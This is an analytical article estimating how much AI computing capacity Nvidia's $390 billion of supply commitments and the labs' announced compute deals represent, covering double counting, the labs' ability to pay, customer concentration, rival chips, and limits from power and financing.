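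Anthropic announced its main Nvidia deal in November 2025, together with Nvidia and Microsoft. It committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia systems, and to contract for up to another gigawatt. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Kress said that month that the $500 billion in visibility did not yet fully include the deal, according to Longport.

The $30 billion commitment is firmer than the one for "up to" a gigawatt, which has no minimum. Anthropic owes the money to Microsoft, which buys the hardware from Nvidia. Microsoft could use systems it already has or has ordered, so the rental contract might lead to much less than $30 billion in new sales for Nvidia.

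### One gigawatt, counted several times

Suppose a lab rents a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from a cloud company for five years at $14 billion a year. The cloud company spends $60 billion on the data center, including $40 billion on Nvidia systems, and Nvidia orders $11 billion of parts. All three companies can count this project in the figures they report. The rent is invented, but the other amounts are close to Nvidia's estimates.

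| Company | Figure it reports | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Compute commitments | 70 |
| Cloud company | Backlog | 70 |
| Cloud company | Capital spending | 60 |
| Nvidia | Customer orders | 40 |
| Nvidia | Supply commitments | 11 |

Adding up these rows gives $251 billion for a data center that cost $60 billion. If the lab, the cloud company and Nvidia each announced the same gigawatt, a news reader could count three. The reader could count a fourth if the cloud company were a hyperscaler that rented the capacity from a neocloud, as some do, and the neocloud announced it too.

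According to Nvidia's August figures, its neocloud partners expected to have 8 gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Adding that to OpenAI's 12 gigawatts, the other lab's 2 gigawatts and about 5.7 gigawatts for Amazon gives nearly 28 gigawatts, though these amounts could overlap substantially.

But OpenAI and the other lab may rent much of their capacity from those neoclouds or from Amazon. The Ohio campus is presumably separate, because OpenAI is leasing it from a developer and the first building opens long after 2026. If the labs rented all their other capacity from Amazon and the neoclouds, the true total would be about 18 gigawatts, so the possible range is 18 to 28 gigawatts. The published figures don't narrow it further.

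The best way to avoid double counting is to count at only one point in the supply chain. Existing capacity can be counted by who owns the installed systems. For future capacity, Nvidia's deliveries would be a better basis than the labs' announcements, because Nvidia sells each system only once.

### Whether the labs can pay

A lab can keep its promise only if it keeps raising or earning enough money. To estimate what the promises would cost, suppose each gigawatt requires $40 billion of hardware and $20 billion of buildings and power equipment. A cloud company recovering the hardware cost over five years and the rest over 20 would need about $9 billion a year per gigawatt, before electricity, interest and profit.

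At that rate, 12 gigawatts would cost OpenAI at least $108 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales extended over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI, however, described itself as "rapidly growing".

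A figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue circulated in September. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full. OpenAI can't spend the money its partners keep, so the lower figure is a better guide to what it can pay.

OpenAI is still losing money. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

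OpenAI doesn't have to pay for all 12 gigawatts yet, and some of it is older, cheaper hardware. If it could spend half its revenue on this capacity, it would need revenue of about $216 billion a year by the end of 2030, more than four times the current level. That means growing about 44% a year. It has recently grown much faster, with third-quarter revenue almost three times what it was a year earlier. Revenue has been flat for two months, which is too short a time to show that growth has ended. But if it stayed at $50 billion a year, investors would have to cover most of the cost of OpenAI's plans.

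In its November IPO, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If all of that went to the company rather than to earlier shareholders, it would cover the basic cost of 2 gigawatts for about four and a half years.

A public listing also makes it easier for Anthropic to raise more money. Investors valued the company at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, so selling new shares worth 5% of the company would have raised almost $90 billion. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, then recovered to about 45% above it by 4 December. Selling shares can therefore pay for a lot of computing while investors are optimistic, but would raise the least in a slump, when Anthropic's revenue might also be weak.

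Nvidia expects the labs it supports financially to provide a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. That would mean they buy about $185 billion of hardware, enough for 4.6 gigawatts. These purchases would add about $42 billion a year to the labs' costs. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $100 billion in July. The two labs could plausibly cover the added costs from one year of such purchases, but several years in a row would require much more revenue.

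Investors are covering the gap for now. AI companies raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, and about 70% of such funding goes to compute, according to Nvidia's figures in Estrada's article. Some of that money came from Nvidia, which has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. The labs' commitments are therefore partly a bet on future revenue by investors, including Nvidia, which also sells the hardware.

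### How concentrated Nvidia's customers are

Three companies accounted for 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) gives their shares as 16%, 15% and 13%, or about $28 billion, $27 billion and $23 billion. Two customers accounted for 36% of revenue in fiscal 2026, and no customer reached 10% in fiscal 2023, according to 龙's *三家客户贡献44%营收，英伟达越来越依赖大客户了*, a Chinese summary of The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers*.

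These three may not use the hardware themselves. Nvidia's *Segment Information* lists distributors and contract manufacturers as examples of direct customers. The Information suggested that Dell and Hon Hai (Foxconn's parent company) could be among the three, since both build Nvidia's processors into servers that they sell. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in its latest quarter, which makes it about the right size to be one of them.

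If Dell stopped buying, its customers could order similar systems from another manufacturer, so the 44% overstates how much demand Nvidia would lose if one direct customer left. The locations of direct customers are similarly misleading about where demand comes from. Nvidia estimated that in fiscal 2026, end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of the data center revenue it received from companies based in Taiwan.

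Whether Nvidia gets paid depends more on its direct customers. Five of them owed about $44 billion in July, or 70% of its receivables, compared with three that owed 56% in January. If a reseller couldn't pay, Nvidia would take a loss even with strong demand for the hardware.

Hyperscalers provided 52% of Nvidia's total revenue in the October quarter. That share depends partly on which companies Nvidia counts as hyperscalers. In the July quarter, Nvidia moved a company from its mixed group to the hyperscalers because that company's business model had changed, and restated the earlier figures to match.

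Nvidia doesn't publish revenue for individual hyperscalers. The Information thought Google and Amazon were unlikely to be among its largest customers, because both also use many of their own chips. Amazon's plan could change that. At the revenue per GPU that Nvidia expects in Ohio, 2 million GPUs would cost Amazon $25 billion to $33 billion a quarter, as much as Nvidia's largest direct customers spent in six months. Amazon would probably pay less, because it designs some of its own networking equipment.

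The final users may be more concentrated than either list suggests. OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon, so trouble at OpenAI could lead four of Nvidia's customers to reduce their orders, which Nvidia's accounts would show as separate cutbacks.

### Capacity that runs on other chips

Nvidia's figures exclude the computing capacity that labs and hyperscalers get from other chips. Google designs AI processors called TPUs, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. Anthropic uses both, along with Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, which it and Google expected to provide more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. An estimate of Anthropic's capacity based only on its Nvidia deals would miss much of what it uses.

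In the same month, OpenAI announced plans for 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main direct rival, and 10 gigawatts of its own chips, which it is developing with Broadcom. Together, these plans exceed its 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, so the Nvidia figure leaves out much of the capacity OpenAI is planning. All of these figures include plans, so OpenAI may not end up running more capacity on other chips than on Nvidia's.

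On the August call, the analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in labs that were designing competing chips, and mentioned OpenAI's claims that its Jalapeño chip was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips only run finished models, and only for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's handle every stage from preparing data to running agents and are available in every cloud. He said he had "100% confidence" that the labs would remain customers.

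Huang had an obvious interest in giving that answer, and running finished models is a large and growing part of what labs do. But a comparison with Blackwell is of limited use now that Nvidia has begun shipping Vera Rubin. While computing capacity is scarce, the labs can use both their own chips and Nvidia's. If capacity became plentiful, a lab that had already paid to design and make its own chips would probably use those first and rent fewer of Nvidia's.

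Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which The Information considers major Nvidia buyers, are also developing AI chips, according to 龙. Many of these chips need TSMC's wafers and the same high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's, so they compete with Nvidia's for supplies as well as customers. Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments reserves some capacity that would otherwise have been available to them. If Nvidia ordered more than it needs, it could reduce the supply of other AI chips by more than it increases the supply of its own.

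## How much compute the $390 billion can represent

Outsiders can convert Nvidia's supply commitments into a rough amount of computing capacity. This avoids the double counting in customers' announcements. But anyone who concludes that customers have locked in that capacity is relying on four premises:

1. Nvidia orders only what it expects to sell.
2. Its expectation rests on firm orders from customers.
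3. The parts and capacity it pays for become finished AI systems.
4. Customers can power, house and pay for those systems.

An estimate of future deliveries doesn't need firm orders, since customers often buy hardware without being obliged to. Calling those deliveries "locked in" is a stronger claim, and it is false if customers can still decide not to buy.

### Why Nvidia might order more than it expects to sell

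Nvidia's margins give it good reason to order too much. Suppose $1 of parts goes into systems that sell for $3.64, a gross margin of 72.5%. Nvidia then misses $2.64 of gross profit for every dollar of parts it lacks, but loses at most $1 for every dollar of parts it can't use.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller earns the most on average by ordering enough to meet demand on a certain share of days. That share is the profit from selling one more paper, divided by the sum of that profit and the loss on one unsold paper. For Nvidia, the share is 2.64 ÷ (2.64 + 1), or 72.5%. It would be 84% if Nvidia could recover half the cost of unused parts.

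Suppose the parts for Nvidia's expected sales cost $100 billion, and its actual need follows a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $20 billion. Its best order would be $112 billion of parts if leftovers were worthless, or $120 billion if it could recover half their cost. If Nvidia had chosen the whole $390 billion this way, it would expect to use only $325 billion to $348 billion of it.

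The formula assumes that Nvidia can buy as many parts as it likes. It probably can't for fiscal 2028, when it expects to be short of supply. It may have been able to order generously for fiscal 2029, because much of the new capacity that Uko described arrives from 2027 through 2028. But if Nvidia ended up with leftover parts, it would probably be losing money on its guarantees and shares at the same time, which is a reason to order less than the formula suggests.

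On Nvidia's August call, Kress cited the supply commitments as a reason for confidence in the company's growth. Using Nvidia's sales forecast as a reason to trust the commitments would therefore be circular.

### How much rests on firm orders

This is the weakest of the four premises. Nvidia has purchase orders for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, but customers have generally been able to cancel such orders. It can't have many orders of any kind for products it hasn't launched. In July, about $100 billion of the $279 billion, or 36%, was due after January 2028. Even Amazon's unusually specific plan ends in July 2028. Nvidia must be relying on customers' forecasts and its own judgment for most of the later supplies.

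Apart from the AI labs that need Nvidia's financial support, Kress expected the buyers to be investment-grade customers "or those that are backed by one". Good credit makes customers more likely to be able to pay, but it doesn't oblige them to order. A hyperscaler with an excellent credit rating can cut its budget more easily than a neocloud that has already borrowed to build.

### From dollars to gigawatts

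This estimate is illustrative, and Nvidia has not published it. It assumes that the $390 billion is the whole cost of Nvidia's future sales and that the gross margin is 72.5%, the middle of the company's forecast for fiscal 2028. Cost is then 27.5% of revenue, so the supplies would support about $1.42 trillion of sales. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt for Vera Rubin, those sales would represent about 35 gigawatts.

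That is roughly eight times the capacity planned for the Ohio campus. At the campus's ratio of GPUs to power, it corresponds to about 12.5 million GPUs, six times the number in Amazon's plan.

The result depends heavily on the generation of hardware. Huang and Kress gave these figures on the August call.

| Hardware | Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt ($ billion) | Gigawatts per $100 billion of sales |
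|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 3 to 5 | 20 to 33 |
| Hopper | 18 | 5.6 |
| Grace Blackwell | 25 | 4.0 |
| Vera Rubin | 40 | 2.5 |
| Later generations | "Higher" | Fewer than 2.5 |

Revenue per gigawatt has risen partly because Nvidia now sells more of the equipment inside the data center, including central processors and several kinds of networking. Huang wants to keep raising it. When asked whether it could reach $60 billion or $80 billion, he didn't give a number but said the ideal was to fit as much computing as possible into each gigawatt.

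Kress called the $40 billion a "revenue opportunity", so it may assume that a customer buys Nvidia's full range of products. The figure includes processors based on technology from Groq, a chip company that Nvidia partnered with, but Huang expected the vast majority of data centers to use only the standard Vera Rubin racks. Customers such as Amazon also design some of their own networking equipment. Average revenue per gigawatt could therefore be well below $40 billion. Nvidia's estimate for Ohio of $150 billion to $200 billion for 4.25 gigawatts works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt.

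A simpler conversion divides the $390 billion by what Nvidia pays for the parts in one gigawatt of systems. Those parts cost $11 billion if Nvidia earns $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt at a 72.5% margin. The table changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Sales ($ trillion) | Nvidia's cost per gigawatt ($ billion) | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.42 | 11.0 | 35 |
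| Margin of 71%, same revenue per gigawatt | 1.34 | 11.6 | 34 |
| Margin of 75%, same revenue per gigawatt | 1.56 | 10.0 | 39 |
| Nvidia raises its prices 10% | 1.56 | 11.0 | 35 |
| Parts cost 15% more | 1.23 | 12.7 | 31 |
| Revenue of $35 billion per gigawatt | 1.42 | 9.6 | 41 |
| Revenue of $47 billion per gigawatt | 1.42 | 12.9 | 30 |
| Revenue of $60 billion per gigawatt from fiscal 2029 | 1.42 | 11.0, then 16.5 | 31 |

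Raising Nvidia's prices by 10% adds about $140 billion to sales but no computing capacity, because customers pay more for the same parts. Price increases that Nvidia had already arranged by August take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028. An estimate that used the higher margin but kept revenue per gigawatt at $40 billion would give 39 gigawatts, overstating the capacity by 10%.

When parts are more expensive, each dollar of commitments buys fewer gigawatts. Kress told analysts in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year". She gave this as the main reason for lowering the margin forecast. If Nvidia signed its newest contracts at those prices, its cost per gigawatt could be above $11 billion even if the average over earlier contracts was not.

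The last row assumes that about $150 billion of the supplies go into systems sold from fiscal 2029 onward for $60 billion per gigawatt, the figure Huang was asked about. The commitments would then support about 22 gigawatts of Vera Rubin and 9 gigawatts of its successors.

### Why 35 gigawatts is neither a ceiling nor a floor

Nvidia can deliver more than its commitments cover, because it also uses parts that it already has or hasn't yet ordered. The $390 billion excludes the $31.6 billion of inventory Nvidia held in July, which would be enough for almost 3 gigawatts more at $11 billion per gigawatt. It also excludes supplies that Nvidia paid for in advance. Nvidia doesn't need long contracts for parts such as cables or circuit boards, which it can order a few months ahead if they aren't scarce.

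The $390 billion can also buy less compute. Nvidia may have to pay for an idle production line under a take-or-pay contract, and parts may be faulty or arrive too late for their intended product. If Nvidia could use only three quarters of the supplies, that would be enough for about 27 gigawatts.

The amount of compute depends on the mix of parts as well as the total. In the hypothetical rack from the first section, memory was 40% of the cost. At that share, a gigawatt needs $4.4 billion of memory and $6.6 billion of other parts. If half of the $390 billion is for memory, Nvidia would have arranged enough memory for 44 gigawatts, but only enough of the other parts for 30.

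If Nvidia couldn't get more of those other parts, it would deliver 30 gigawatts and have a large surplus of memory. If it could, it would spend about $98 billion on top of the $390 billion and deliver 44 gigawatts. Nvidia's statement that the commitments are "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities" suggests that the money isn't divided the way the cost of a finished rack is.

Several of these errors could occur together. The estimate falls to 23 gigawatts if parts cost 15% more and a quarter of the supplies are unusable. It rises to 45 gigawatts if revenue is $35 billion per gigawatt and Nvidia meets a tenth of its costs from outside the commitments. A central estimate in the thirties is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't justify treating 35 as precise.

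### What the fiscal 2028 forecast adds

Nvidia's revenue forecasts provide a partial check. They imply revenue of about $424 billion for fiscal 2027 and $741 billion for fiscal 2028. The $390 billion would cover about 1.9 years of costs at the level expected for fiscal 2028, about $204 billion a year.

Nvidia may not have secured everything it needs for fiscal 2028. In July, its commitments due that fiscal year covered only 43% of the expected cost, or about 55% with surplus parts from the end of fiscal 2027. Nvidia has since added an estimated $140 billion of commitments, which would more than cover the remaining cost if they were all for fiscal 2028, but wouldn't change the share covered if they were all for later years.

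Yet Huang told analysts in August that Nvidia already had the supply for about 70% growth. He must have been counting supply that Nvidia hadn't yet committed to buy, such as capacity that suppliers had planned from its forecasts. This is fairly direct evidence that the commitments don't set an upper limit on deliveries.

Under the forecast, Nvidia's revenue would grow 75% in fiscal 2028, but the gigawatts it delivers would grow less than 20%, because each gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs customers much more than a gigawatt of Grace Blackwell. About 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers. If that share holds and all of fiscal 2028's systems are Vera Rubin, Nvidia will deliver about 17 gigawatts that year. It will have delivered about 15 gigawatts in fiscal 2027 if Vera Rubin brings in $80 billion and the rest of that year's data center revenue comes from Grace Blackwell. The $80 billion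 consists of the $20 billion from the October quarter and half of the data center revenue expected in the January quarter.

Computing capacity should grow faster than gigawatts, since newer systems do more work with the same power. Kress put Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt at 30 times that of Grace Blackwell Ultra. The average gain is probably much smaller. Companies tend to choose favorable workloads for such comparisons, and it would be odd for Nvidia to charge only 60% more per gigawatt for 30 times the output when it can't meet demand. But if the average gain is more than 60%, Nvidia's customers will gain computing capacity faster than Nvidia gains revenue.

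Kress described Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth as "supply-constrained", while customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling. If supply is the limit, extra memory lets Nvidia sell more systems, and so more compute, instead of only adding to its inventory, provided that it can get the other parts too. Customers' forecasts still exceed Nvidia's by $106 billion, which equals roughly 2.5 gigawatts of data center systems.

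The true gap may be smaller if customers have exaggerated their needs, but its direction is still informative for the near term. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028, and by then it should have used about $240 billion of the $390 billion, which corresponds to about 22 of the 35 gigawatts. The other 13 or so deserve much less confidence because they are for a period in which Nvidia has neither forecast its sales nor predicted a shortage.

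"Supply-constrained" also doesn't specify which supply is short. James Schneider, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked Huang to rank the constraints, suggesting power and buildings, memory, and wafers as candidates. Huang didn't rank them, but he talked about new capacity and better yields, meaning that more of what a factory makes is usable. He sounded more like he was describing chip and memory plants than power stations. Better yields could also give Nvidia more systems from some of the same supply contracts.

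### Power, buildings and money

Customers would need to find power and space for about 17 gigawatts of new systems in fiscal 2028 alone, if none replaced older ones. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt. The sites would also need power for cooling and other equipment. The 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, and probably the $40 billion per gigawatt, refer only to the power that reaches the computers. If cooling and other equipment add 20%, the sites would need more than 20 gigawatts.

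Customers have to secure land, power and buildings so far ahead that they must have started preparing most of the sites for fiscal 2028 by 2025 or early 2026. They can't easily add many more now, even if Nvidia finds extra parts.

There is little sign so far that hardware is sitting idle for lack of electricity. Kress said in August that Nvidia's systems were fully utilized in every cloud it serves, and Kerravala reported that hyperscalers got Vera Rubin running quickly. But the first racks of a new generation presumably go to the sites that are ready for them, so a power shortage is more likely to show up once Nvidia is shipping several gigawatts of Vera Rubin every quarter. It could also take a while to affect Nvidia's revenue, because a delivered rack counts as a sale even if the customer puts it in storage.

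Customers can avoid some of these limits by replacing old systems. A cloud company that replaces a gigawatt of Hopper hardware with Vera Rubin needs little or no extra power, though it may need new cooling. The company gets far more computing capacity and Nvidia gets up to $40 billion, but the company's total gigawatts don't increase. The 35 gigawatts are therefore an estimate of the systems Nvidia could sell, and the net addition to the world's AI data centers would be smaller. Few owners have reason to remove older chips while they still rent for high prices, so replacement probably won't make a large difference until supply improves.

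Money may limit some buyers more than power does. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt for a complete data center, 17 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion and the full 35 about $2.1 trillion. Based on their capital spending, hyperscalers might spend $356 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2028, enough to buy about 9 gigawatts of its systems. Other customers would have to buy the remaining 8 gigawatts or so, and complete data centers for that capacity would cost about $500 billion.

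Nvidia coincidentally hopes to raise about the same amount through its preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock and four other investors. The investors would presumably provide the money over several years, so it couldn't cover the whole cost in one year. Neoclouds and labs would also need to borrow elsewhere, sell shares or pay from revenue.

Huang was more optimistic, telling analysts he had heard that investors in AI data centers were now earning their money back in less than a year. If that were typical, almost any lender would want to fund a data center, and it would be hard to explain why Nvidia guarantees leases and promises minimum payments to get projects funded. Some existing hardware may pay for itself that quickly at today's rents, but lenders may not trust those rents to last.

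In fiscal 2028, a shortage of parts looks like the main limit on Nvidia's total deliveries, although individual customers may run short of power or money first. In fiscal 2029, new factories should make parts easier to get, and sites and financing are more likely to limit how many systems customers can take.

### Checks from outside the supply figures

As Blackwood pointed out, Nvidia hasn't published how many Vera Rubin systems it has shipped or their average price. Outsiders therefore can't multiply the number of systems by the power each one uses. They have to compare the estimate with other figures, most of which measure something slightly different.

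Neocloud capacity provides a rough check on Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners to add 5 gigawatts during 2026, which would have brought it about $125 billion at Grace Blackwell's $25 billion per gigawatt. Its revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises should reach roughly $173 billion in fiscal 2027, so neoclouds would account for about 70% of that total. That share is believable, which suggests that the revenue per gigawatt isn't wildly wrong. However, both sets of figures come from Nvidia, and some of the systems installed in 2026 were probably delivered in 2025.

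Amazon's plan offers a similar check on the number of chips. At the Ohio ratio, 17 gigawatts is about 6 million GPUs a year. Amazon plans to add a million a year, about a sixth of the total, which is a plausible share for one of the largest cloud companies.

Electricity forecasts are more independent of Nvidia. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. In its main scenario, consumption would reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, so average power draw would rise by roughly 10 gigawatts a year.

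If the 17 gigawatts of systems in the fiscal 2028 estimate ran at 80% of full power, they would use about 14 gigawatts. Nvidia alone would then add more in one year than the agency expected from the entire industry, not counting cooling or other companies' chips. The agency made its projection before most of the increase in AI spending, so it was probably too low. But some of the new systems could also replace older ones, be installed late or use less power than assumed, which would explain part of the difference.

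An estimate based on TSMC's output would be a better test because it would not use Nvidia's revenue, margin or supply commitments. It would take the number of processors that TSMC can package for Nvidia, subtract the faulty ones, and multiply the rest by the power each needs. If the number of working processors came out far below 6 million for fiscal 2028, either the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt would be too low or Nvidia's sales forecast would be too high.
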